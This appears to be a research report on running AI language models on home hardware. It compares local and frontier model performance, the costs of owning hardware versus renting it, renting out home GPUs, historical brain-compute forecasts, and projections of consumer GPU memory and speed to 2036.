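Ackerman writes that most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory and that high-end gaming laptops have 32. That is enough for smaller AI models. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 4.3 gigabytes, and a laptop that reads its memory at 90 gigabytes a second could run it at up to 21 tokens per second. The same model fits on an 8-gigabyte graphics card, the most common size among Steam's users. Android Authority calls running any advanced model "essentially impossible" with 16 gigabytes and no suitable accelerator, which is right if "advanced" means close to the best models available.

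Epoch AI's data show that a model small enough for a cheap laptop can match or beat GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in May 2024, on two tests. GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 74% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects. A year later, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61% and 74%.

Many new laptops have a neural processing unit, or NPU, with circuits that do the arithmetic in AI models using little power. An NPU can save battery and shorten the wait before an answer begins. It doesn't let the laptop hold a bigger model, and it does little to increase how fast a model generates text because it doesn't make the laptop read its memory faster.

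Mixture-of-experts models can let a small machine run a larger model. Tsai (2026), in *Mac Studio 2026*, quotes the technology writer Federico Viticci, who gives a speed of about 17 tokens per second for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac mini with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 17.5 gigabytes, so the computer presumably keeps some of them on its solid-state drive and fetches them when needed. The Qwen model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, while a dense model would need all of them and be painfully slow to run this way.

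Phones have less memory for AI because the operating system and other apps share it. Osman describes GPT-4o-quality AI running on an iPhone but doesn't name a model or a test. Epoch AI's data partly support this claim. Hunyuan-4B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Tencent, takes up only about 2.3 gigabytes at 4 bits. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, well above GPT-4o, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, far below GPT-4o. If a phone can read 60 gigabytes a second from memory, it can generate at most about 26 tokens per second with a model of this size. Phones are therefore fast enough for small models, but these models are less consistent than their best scores suggest.

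### How far home models trail the best

Epoch AI compared the models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It set a size limit of 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it, then looked for the best-scoring open-weight models under those limits. For each test, it fitted one straight line to the rising scores of these small models and another to those of the best models of any kind. The small models' lag is the average number of months between the two lines.

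| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, in December 2024. But the best models had improved by July 2025, and GPT-5 scored 85% that August, the last month in Epoch AI's data.

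The four lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, which has no fixed answers to train for, shows the longest lag, as one would expect if the warning is right. Hunyuan-4B's uneven scores are also consistent with the warning, but they could also be due to its size, since a small model has less room to store facts and MMLU-Pro requires more of them.

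Several other choices in the method affect the result. Epoch AI took the scores from test organisations and developers instead of running each model on a gaming card, so a 4-bit copy at home could do a little worse. The size limits assume 8,000 tokens of text, but many of the best small models in the data are reasoning models, which often write more than that. On the other hand, the method leaves out models that fit only partly on the card. Epoch AI thinks including them would shorten the lag modestly, but with slower or worse output.

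The small models were catching up on LM Arena, where their ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models. If those rates had continued, the small models would have narrowed the gap by 45 points by August 2026. Such trends can easily change when companies release new kinds of model, so this projection is weak evidence about the present gap.

### Where the gap stands now

Qwen3.8 27B may well be the best model that fits on one gaming card. OpenZeka reports that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any open-weight model with fewer than 40 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored 69 in 2025, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

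In October 2026, after an NVIDIA event for journalists, Ackerman wrote that models like Qwen 3.8 were still behind both the best cloud models and mainstream ones such as Anthropic's Opus, but were "getting pretty close" for everyday tasks such as coding and managing a calendar. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, in which small models could handle most one-off questions.

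Osman's claims suggest two very different lags. He says that by March 2026 a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with more memory than any gaming card, could run a model as good as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. He gives no test results for this claim. He also forecasts that a model as good as GLM 5.2 will fit on a 32-gigabyte gaming card in late 2027, about 18 months after his talk, and calls this estimate conservative.

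Osman's second estimate can be checked against a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that Osman also cites. The study examined 51 open models and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, shrinking a model from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months. This is close to Osman's figure and longer than the lag that Epoch AI found, even though GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model and not necessarily the world's best. But the study used short tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and it measured size by parameter count, although a mixture-of-experts model like GLM 5.2 uses only some of its parameters at a time.

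A reasonable guess is that the best model a gaming card can run is still about a year behind on short questions, though plausible estimates range from perhaps six months to a year and a half.

### Long tasks are harder

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and running it again, so small differences in reliability matter much more than they do in a single answer. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 97%. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the second 5% (0.97^100). Real agents can correct some mistakes, which makes the difference smaller, but a weaker model is probably worse at that too. The lag on agent tasks is therefore likely to be longer than on the tests Epoch AI used.

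Models that run on home computers have nevertheless become usable as agents. Osman says that Mistral 7B, a widely admired small model from 2023, could not do agentic work at all. In his account, the first home models to work well in coding tools such as Claude Code were GLM 4.5 and its smaller version, GLM 4.5 Air, in 2025. GLM 4.5 Air needed at least four RTX 3090 cards or one RTX PRO 6000. Newer, more capable models can do this work on a single RTX 3090 or RTX 5090.

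Memory is a further obstacle, because an agent has to keep track of files, instructions and the results of earlier steps. Some local models can accept a million tokens, but the owner's machine may not have enough memory for that many. At the memory use per token that Epoch AI assumes, a million tokens would need a KV cache of more than 800 gigabytes. Models built for long texts need much less, but the cache still has to fit on the card alongside the parameters. Someone with a 32-gigabyte card may have to choose a smaller model, or have the agent discard or summarise earlier steps, and either could make the agent less reliable.

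Agents also take time. Signal65 measured one step of an agent's work, in which the machine already had 32,000 tokens in its cache, read 512 new ones and wrote 128. With the dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a step took 12.7 seconds on the DGX Spark and about 14 on the Ryzen AI Halo. With GPT-OSS 120B, it took 3.7 and 4.3 seconds, respectively. A task with 100 such steps would take the DGX Spark 21 minutes with the Qwen model and 6 with GPT-OSS 120B.

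## Will people buy hardware for AI or rent it?

For most households, renting AI costs much less than buying a machine to run it. A $3,999 desktop that runs an open-weight model for half an hour a day costs about $37 per million tokens it generates, while companies have sold the same model's output for about 60 cents per million. Heavy use narrows the gap, and agents working on long tasks can close it. Some people also want their own machine for other reasons, such as privacy. Businesses and enthusiasts are buying hardware for AI, but there is little sign so far that ordinary households are.

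### Why sharing a server is cheaper

A data centre can serve many users with each reading of a model's parameters, which engineers call batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model working on short texts. The GPU time that each token takes up is the larger of these two numbers:

time to read the parameters / number of requests served together

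time to do the arithmetic for one token

With the 8-billion-parameter model and 100-teraflop card described earlier, reading the model from memory takes 16 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.16 milliseconds. Sharing each read among 100 users cuts the card time per token from 16 milliseconds to 0.16, in theory without making anyone wait longer for an answer. Adding more than 100 users doesn't reduce the time per token any further, because the arithmetic is then the limit.

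Gains on this scale are possible in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that continuous batching, which lets new requests join as others finish, raised performance by up to 127 times. Memory limits how many requests can be batched, because each needs its own KV cache (*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, 2026). *ShuntServe* (2026), a system for running models on cheap rented GPUs, uses the largest batch that fits in memory. However, large batches can slow down the answers.

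Batching lowers costs only if many requests keep arriving. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran one model on the same pair of rented data-centre GPUs at different loads. A million tokens of output cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 per second. Even the lower rate is 86,400 requests a day, far more than a household makes.

Companies that rent a GPU for their own use face the same problem. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that one rented GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match the price of a service charging $0.60 per million tokens. Based on the paper's tests, a GPU busy 70% of the time would produce 288 million a month.

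Data centres also have more efficient chips. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) report in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that data-centre chips achieve 1.4 to 7.4 times the accuracy per watt of chips in personal machines on the same work. Data centres have some costs that households mostly avoid, such as cooling and annual maintenance, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) includes in its estimate of the hourly cost of a GPU. These costs are small compared with the savings from sharing hardware.

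### What an owned machine costs

The owner's cost per million tokens is:

((purchase price − resale value) / hours of use + electricity per hour) / millions of tokens per hour

AMD's Ryzen AI Halo costs $3,999. If its owner uses it 25% of the time for three years, or 6,570 hours, and then sells it for $1,000, the hardware costs 45.6 cents per hour of use. Electricity adds 2.6 cents an hour if the machine draws 150 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The machine generates 43.3 tokens a second with GPT-OSS 120B, or about 156,000 an hour, so at 48.2 cents an hour, a million tokens cost $3.09.

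For comparison, several companies in 2025 charged about $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-OSS 120B. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* uses the same two figures as the ends of its price range. The last column of the table uses the $0.60 price.

| Utilisation | Use per day | Tokens written per month | Owner's cost per month | Owner's cost per million | Renting the same output |
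|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 minutes | 2.3 million | $84 | $37 | $1.40 a month |
| 25% | 6 hours | 28 million | $88 | $3.09 | $17 a month |
| 90% | 21.6 hours | 102 million | $100 | $0.98 | $61 a month |

On these assumptions, an owner pays more than a renter even at 90% utilisation. Running several tasks at once in a batch could lower the owner's cost per token, though a mixture-of-experts model like this one gains less from small batches because each request may need different experts. The memory shortage could also keep second-hand prices high. If the Halo resold for $3,000, its tokens would cost about 43 cents per million at 90% utilisation, less than the rental price, but still $1.14 at 25%.

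Most people who pay for AI have a subscription. Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, according to Ackerman. The $20 plan costs $720 over three years, less than a quarter of what the Halo loses in value, and includes stronger models than the Halo can run. The $200 plan costs $7,200 over three years, so a heavy user could save money with a Halo, but only if a weaker and slower model would do.

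Buying hardware looks better when sellers compare it with renting more expensive models. AMD's *Agent Computers* compares the Halo with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as GPT-OSS 120B. In that comparison, the Halo saves up to $750 a month in fees and pays for itself around the sixth month. The same tokens would cost $30 to $38 a month at GPT-OSS prices, and the Halo would take about ten years to pay for itself. AMD's comparison makes sense only for someone who would otherwise pay for Sonnet and gets equally useful work from the model at home.

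*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Knoop and Holtmann calculated that an RTX 5090 would pay for itself in 292 days if it handled 30 million tokens a day, a small company's workload of about 350 tokens a second around the clock. At 1 million tokens a day, it would take about 24 years. They assumed that the card costs $2,000. At the $6,599 that Newegg charged in November 2026, the two periods become about 2.6 years and 79 years.

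People who already own a suitable computer pay only for electricity. On the Halo that comes to about 16 cents per million tokens, which is cheaper than renting. But someone who generates 2.3 million tokens a month would save only about a dollar.

### Agents that reread their work

Most of what agents process is text they read, so counting only the tokens a model writes is misleading. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far, and a service charges for reading it. A home machine can keep that record in its KV cache and read only what is new.

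The Halo took 4.3 seconds to run Signal65's agent step with GPT-OSS 120B and 32,000 tokens already in the cache. At 25% utilisation, the step would cost the owner about 0.06 cents. A service that charged the full $0.15 per million tokens for all input, including cached tokens, would charge 0.5 cents, roughly nine times as much. At that price, owning the Halo would be cheaper at any utilisation above about 3%.

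Many services give a discount for text they have already processed. If the discount is 90%, the step costs 0.063 cents, and owning is cheaper only if the machine is in use more than about 23% of the time, or five and a half hours a day. The answer therefore depends heavily on this discount, which most buyers never look at. The calculation also slightly favours the home machine, because it leaves out the time needed to read the first 32,000 tokens.

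The use of AI agents is growing quickly. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, traffic from agents overtook traffic from people around 1 February 2026. Each agent request used about fifteen times as many tokens as a request from a person. An agent that sorts documents or checks code overnight doesn't need to be fast, so a slow home machine may be good enough. Such work is also the easiest way for one person to keep the machine busy.

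### How falling prices affect the owner

The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling so fast that hardware that saves its owner money this year may not save any next year. Researchers disagree about how fast. Epoch AI found that the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, based on the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models' longer answers. In its data on hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the strongest performance but only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

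Two recent studies cover all kinds of models and find slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses prices and sales on OpenRouter, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices from 86 providers. Both adjust for the models' abilities, much as statisticians adjust computer prices.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Price after one year, starting from $100 |
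|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model reaching a set score | Three years to early 2025 | $0.11 to $11 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Best-value models, cost of a whole benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on OpenRouter, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | $29 |
| Zhu | List prices of all tested models | January 2025 to July 2026 | $60 |

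The faster declines are more relevant to someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and the slower ones to someone who chooses an average model. The decline may also have slowed. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, though the estimate is imprecise. Zhu also could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that it has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

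Nearly all of the decline in prices comes from new models. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed, and Zhu also found that existing models' prices barely changed. A renter can switch to a better-value model on the day it comes out, while an owner has already paid for the machine.

Suppose a machine does work in its first year that would cost $1,200 on rented hardware. At constant rental prices, three years of that work would be worth $3,600. If the rental price falls fivefold each year, the same work is worth $240 in the second year and $48 in the third, for a total of about $1,490, half of what the Halo loses in value.

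This is too pessimistic, because owners benefit from better models too. They can download a new open-weight model for free and run it on the same machine. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods alone make AI about three times cheaper each year, with the rest of the fall in price coming from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If better models triple the work the owner's machine can do each year while rental prices fall fivefold, that work is worth $1,200 in the first year, $720 in the second and $432 in the third, or about $2,350 in all. The purchase still loses money, but less of it.

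However, *The Price of Progress* finds that running the most advanced models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because they are bigger and write more before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues that recent training methods work mostly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, so the extra cost will persist. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of any given ability falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on limited data. Ackerman expects some of the rising cost to reach subscribers, as either higher fees or less use for the same fee, and thinks this could make an expensive computer worthwhile. That would be true only for people willing to give up the best models, which aren't available to run at home.

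### Reasons to own a machine anyway

Privacy is the reason owners mention most. A model that runs at home doesn't need to send medical records, client files or passwords to a company, but the software around the model can still leak them. The programmer sunnamed434, who runs models on a mini PC, describes a case in *No, Local AI Won't Replace Your Claude Subscription (My Experience)*. A popular coding agent sent text to a cloud model to generate chat titles, even when the user had chosen a local model. Another user discovered this only because a firewall blocked the connection. The developers later removed the feature.

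Control over when a model changes may be a stronger reason to buy hardware than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a model version after a median of sixteen months. Anyone who has built a routine around that version then has to adapt to another, while a downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file. Access can also end suddenly. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* reports that in June 2026 a US government directive led to the suspension of an advanced model days after its release.

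Owners can also change a model, for example by training it further on their own documents or removing its tendency to refuse certain requests. They have no daily usage limit and can work without an internet connection. A small model on a laptop is useful on a long flight or in a place with poor coverage, when they can't reach a larger one.

A household can get these advantages without running everything at home. Saad-Falcon and Narayan favour sending easy questions to a local model and hard ones to the cloud, which they say cuts energy, computing and cost by 60% to 80% compared with using the cloud for everything. In another of their methods, a cloud model splits a question about a long document into small tasks for a local model, then combines the answers. This method reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. A household that bought a machine to do this would have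 to weigh the machine's price against those savings.

### What buyers have done so far

Demand for Apple's small desktops is the clearest evidence that people buy machines for AI. In MacRumors' *Apple Silicon Exec Explains Mac Mini AI Demand and On-Device Future* (2026), Apple product manager Doug Brooks said the Mac mini and Mac Studio had become the machines of choice for running agents and called demand "incredible". Brooks was promoting the products, but Apple also announced new models in August, earlier in the year than usual. MacRumors' *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini and Mac Studio* (2026) cites a report that the reason was unexpectedly strong demand.

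That demand came largely from businesses. Pandey (2026), in *Blame AI companies for Mac mini and Mac Studio shortage*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were buying these Macs for work with agents. AppleInsider, in *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (2026), doubts that AI explains the shortage but agrees that it gives businesses more reasons to buy Macs. Apple also sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any before, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces a New Mac Sales Record* (2026). It did so while the PC market shrank, but the record covers every kind of Mac, and Apple did not say how many buyers wanted to run AI.

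A Mac mini bought to run an AI agent may not run a model. Saad-Falcon and Narayan write that in almost every personal AI system, the program on the user's machine only organises the work, while the model runs in a data centre. The owner needs a computer that stays on all day and has access to files and email, and a cheap one with little memory is enough. Counting sales of such machines as demand for local AI would therefore overstate that demand.

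Consumers have shown less interest in laptops marketed for AI. Microsoft introduced its Copilot+ brand in 2024 for laptops with a fast NPU. In January 2026 Kevin Terwilliger, a Dell product executive, told PC Gamer that consumers were not choosing computers for their AI features and that these features probably confused them. Chip makers now put NPUs in most new laptop processors, so many people own one without having wanted it. NVIDIA's RTX Spark laptops are a better test of demand, because buyers pay a lot more for the memory that large models need, but these laptops went on sale only in October.

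There is no good household survey of how many people run models at home. Steam's survey covers gamers' hardware, and only 2.3% of systems in it have a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which suggests that few gamers could run the better models quickly. The only other evidence is anecdotes from people who are unusually interested in the subject.

In *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, the reporter Stokel-Walker (2026) describes using two mini PCs to process millions of tokens a day and save on API fees, the charges for using a model through a program. The volume is plausible, since two Halos could write about 7 million tokens in 24 hours. But at $0.15 to $0.60 per million tokens, renting a model to process 3 million tokens a day would cost only $14 to $55 a month, so large savings are likely only if the alternative is a more expensive model.

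sunnamed434 bought a mini PC with 128 gigabytes of memory, a model that now sells for about $2,799, and does not regret it, but still pays for a Claude subscription that costs $100 or $200 a month. On one well-defined coding task, a local model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same result. The local machine wrote 40 to 60 tokens a second, about as fast as Claude. But it took an annoyingly long time to start answering once a conversation grew, and it could run only one or two helper agents at a time. sunnamed434 recommends having both and calls the mini PC an investment in learning how local AI works.

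In *Do you own local AI hardware?*, another owner, jgarr, lists equipment that cost about $11,000 and would now cost $30,000. One of the machines is often off because it uses so much power and gives off so much heat. Another person in the discussion uses a Mac mini to extract tables from technical drawings for a client, which takes 10 to 20 minutes per order. The client has up to 80 orders a day, which would take the machine 13 to 27 hours to process.

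Households have more trouble finding enough work for the machine. DeLong (2026) reports in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that scanning a French book and translating it into English kept a Mac Studio busy for five hours, but that the family's devices are otherwise mostly idle. Translating one such book every week would use the machine 3% of the time.

### Renting out home GPUs for AI

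An owner who can't keep a GPU busy can rent it out. On Vast.ai, individuals and data centres offer GPUs by the hour, and renters get direct use of the machine. Knoop and Holtmann ran all their tests on gaming cards rented there. This market has lasted longer than most earlier attempts to sell home computing time, probably because a good graphics card is worth much more per hour than an ordinary processor.

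The income is still modest compared with the price of a card. Suppose an RTX 5090 rents for 40 cents an hour, the marketplace keeps a quarter, and renters use the card 57% of the time, matching the share of cheaper GPUs in use on Vast.ai before the Pearl mining boom of 2026. The owner receives about $125 a month. At 500 watts, electricity costs $35, which leaves $90. A card that cost $6,599 would take about six years to pay for itself. If the rent were twice as high, it would take about two and a half years, but only if rents didn't fall as faster cards arrived. Someone who already owns the card for gaming can treat the $90 as extra income, as some gamers did with income from mining.

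Salad, a company that resells time on gamers' PCs, makes this easier by running jobs when the owner isn't using the computer. It has advertised tens of thousands of active GPUs, less than 1% of the roughly 14 million cards that Ethereum miners had in 2022. Mining could absorb any number of cards, but renting them out requires customers, many of whom prefer a data centre because they worry about privacy and reliability.

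Volunteers also pool their GPUs for AI. AI Horde, which started in 2022, sends requests for pictures and text to volunteers' computers and rewards the volunteers with points that move their own requests up the queue. Each request runs entirely on one computer, so slow home internet connections do little harm. The project has typically had only hundreds of active machines.

Combining home GPUs to run one large model is much harder. Petals, a research project from 2022, gives each volunteer's GPU a few layers of the model, and every token has to pass through all the layers in order. If ten homes share a model and each transfer between them takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least half a second. Petals ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens a second, which is useful for people who could not otherwise run it but slow for an agent. Pooling works better within one home, where the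 connections are faster. Ackerman mentions that NVIDIA now offers software for this, called PAIR.

Training a model across separate computers needs even more communication. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers spread across three continents and supplied by about 30 contributors. The project showed that distant machines could train a model together, but it used data-centre GPUs, up to 112 NVIDIA H100s at a time, rather than home graphics cards.

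## What AI hardware might a household own in five or ten years?

In five years, a household that spends as much on a graphics card as it would today, after inflation, will probably get two to four times the arithmetic speed but only about one and a half times the memory. If the memory shortage continues, it may get hardly any more memory. Better models will probably matter more than better hardware. Even if models shrink at less than a third of the pace researchers have measured, a gaming card of 2031 could run models that match the best open-weight models of late 2026 on many tasks. The strongest AI of 2031 will almost certainly still run in data centres.

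### A brain for $1,000

Earlier forecasters usually asked when a cheap computer would match the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

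1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion instructions a second by scaling up from the retina, which is about 100,000 times smaller. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), counted connections between nerve cells instead. He multiplied 100 billion cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halves the brain figure, keeps the date and gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

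10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The formula gives about 10^16 for 2023 and 10^17 for 2026.

Moravec's speed forecast came true almost exactly if measured by a graphics card's peak speed, but modern CPUs fall far short of it. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in January 2025, when NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 with a peak of 105 trillion operations a second. That price doesn't include the rest of the computer, however, and Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose machine. By TechSpot's figures, a modern CPU carries out 300 to 800 billion instructions a second, less than 1% of Moravec's target.

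In an earlier check, Grace (2015) also judged Moravec's price curve fairly consistent with actual hardware. Extended to 2015, the curve implied a price of about $1 for a billion operations a second, while the estimate from hardware was $3.

Kurzweil was much too optimistic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would have to be 190 times faster to reach the target he set in 2001. That comparison is a little unfair, because he assumed that simple connection calculations would be cheaper than conventional ones. In 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's specifications imply about 1,700 trillion operations a second, a twelfth of the target. The card also came out two years after the date he predicted. He had extrapolated from the 1990s, when computing per dollar doubled about every year, and assumed that the pace would quicken, but it slowed down.

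Both men expected cheap machines to have far more memory than they do, a shortage familiar to people who run language models at home. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less, and even Apple's $22,299 Mac Studio has only 512 gigabytes. Moravec thought a well-balanced computer should take about a second to run through its memory once, because machines with less memory for their speed are limited to small programs. The RTX 5090 takes 0.3 milliseconds by his measure, which divides bytes by operations per second.

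Moravec was also wrong about who would pay for AI. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. He didn't foresee that companies would share one large machine among millions of customers. He correctly predicted that big computers "at the factory" would do the training and that customers would receive copies of the finished program, which is how open-weight models reach people's homes.

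### How uncertain the brain estimates are

Nobody knows how much computing power would match a human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. The main method is to count signals between nerve cells. With 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

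Carlsmith also criticised Moravec's method. The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It has other abilities, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its signals more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. However, those networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

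More recent papers still use different figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but says the question has "no canonical answer". The table compares several estimates with one RTX 5090. The last two columns assume that speed per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for graphics cards, or every 4.4 years, the slowest of the earlier estimates that Epoch AI lists.

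| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | RTX 5090s needed | Years until one card is enough (fast) | Years until one card is enough (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 190 | 19 | 33 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 950 | 24 | 44 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 95,000 | 41 | 73 |

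Kurzweil argued that even a very large error in the brain estimate would shift the date by only a few years. That was reasonable if computing power doubled every year, since a hundredfold error takes 6.6 doublings to make up. At 2.46 years per doubling, the same error shifts the date by 16 years, and at 4.4 years by 29.

Arithmetic speed may also be the wrong way to compare computers with brains. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead measures how fast a machine moves information internally, and estimates that renting enough hardware to match a brain by that measure cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the time. Kurzweil and Carlsmith both warn that fast enough hardware does not by itself produce human abilities, so none of these dates is a forecast of when a home computer will think like a person.

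### What the same money might buy in 2031 and 2036

A more useful projection starts with a graphics card that people can buy now. The cheapest RTX 5090 at Newegg cost $6,599 in mid-November 2026. Suppose a household can spend that amount, adjusted for inflation, on one in five or ten years.

The table uses a doubling time of eight years for memory and bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found about that doubling time for memory per dollar in data-centre GPUs, and comparing the GTX 1060 with the RTX 5070 gives about the same for bandwidth. Eight years may be too optimistic for memory, since comparisons of ordinary gaming cards give doubling times of roughly 9 to 32 years.

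| Part | Late 2026 | Late 2031 | Late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, doubling every 2.46 years | 105 teraflops | 430 | 1,760 |
| Peak speed, doubling every 4.4 years | 105 teraflops | 230 | 510 |
| Memory, doubling every 8 years | 32 GB | 49 GB | 76 GB |
| Memory, with no gain for the first three years | 32 GB | 38 GB | 59 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, doubling every 8 years | 1,792 GB/s | 2,760 GB/s | 4,260 GB/s |

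At the faster rate, speed grows about 4-fold in five years and 17-fold in ten, compared with about 2-fold and 5-fold at the slower rate. Epoch AI considered doubling times above three years implausible for the cards in its data, but those data end in 2021. The slower projection looks more likely, because Coyle and Hampton put the doubling time since 2015 at 3.7 years, and comparing the GTX 1060 with the RTX 5070 gives 4.2 years.

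The size of model that fits depends on memory, which grows more slowly in both cases. A 32-gigabyte card can hold a 4-bit model with about 40 billion parameters. At that ratio, the 2031 card could hold about 60 billion and the 2036 card about 95 billion. A dense model that filled either card would generate text no faster than one that fills today's card, because bandwidth would have grown only as much as the model. The extra arithmetic speed would shorten the wait before an answer begins and help with making images or running several requests at once.

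A household that cares more about model size could buy a desktop with unified memory. A DGX Spark now costs $4,699 and has 128 gigabytes. At the same eight-year doubling time, that price would buy about 200 gigabytes in 2031 and 300 in 2036. Neither would be enough to hold GLM 5.2, which is about 372 gigabytes.

Most households will spend much less. The most common amount of graphics memory among Steam users has doubled about every five years since 2012, and is now 8 gigabytes. If that continues, the typical gaming PC will have 16 gigabytes in 2031 and 32 in 2036, as much as today's top card. But the most common amount did not rise in the year to November 2026.

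### When memory might get cheaper

The starting price matters almost as much as the growth rate. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) lists $4,288 as the best American price for an RTX 5090 in August, more than double the launch price of $1,999. By November the price was 3.3 times the launch price. If the shortage ended and the card returned to $1,999, the table would be too pessimistic, because buyers would gain as much speed per dollar as they would from four years of progress at the faster rate, or nearly eight at the slower one.

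Some of the price increase seems specific to cards sold separately. Windows Central found RTX 5090 cards starting at $4,799.99, while a complete gaming PC with the same card cost less.

Forecasters disagree about how long memory will stay scarce. Micron expects the shortage to keep worsening through 2028 and has already committed most of its 2027 supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). TrendForce, which tracks the memory market, expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Micron knows its own order book, but it also benefits when worried customers sign long contracts.

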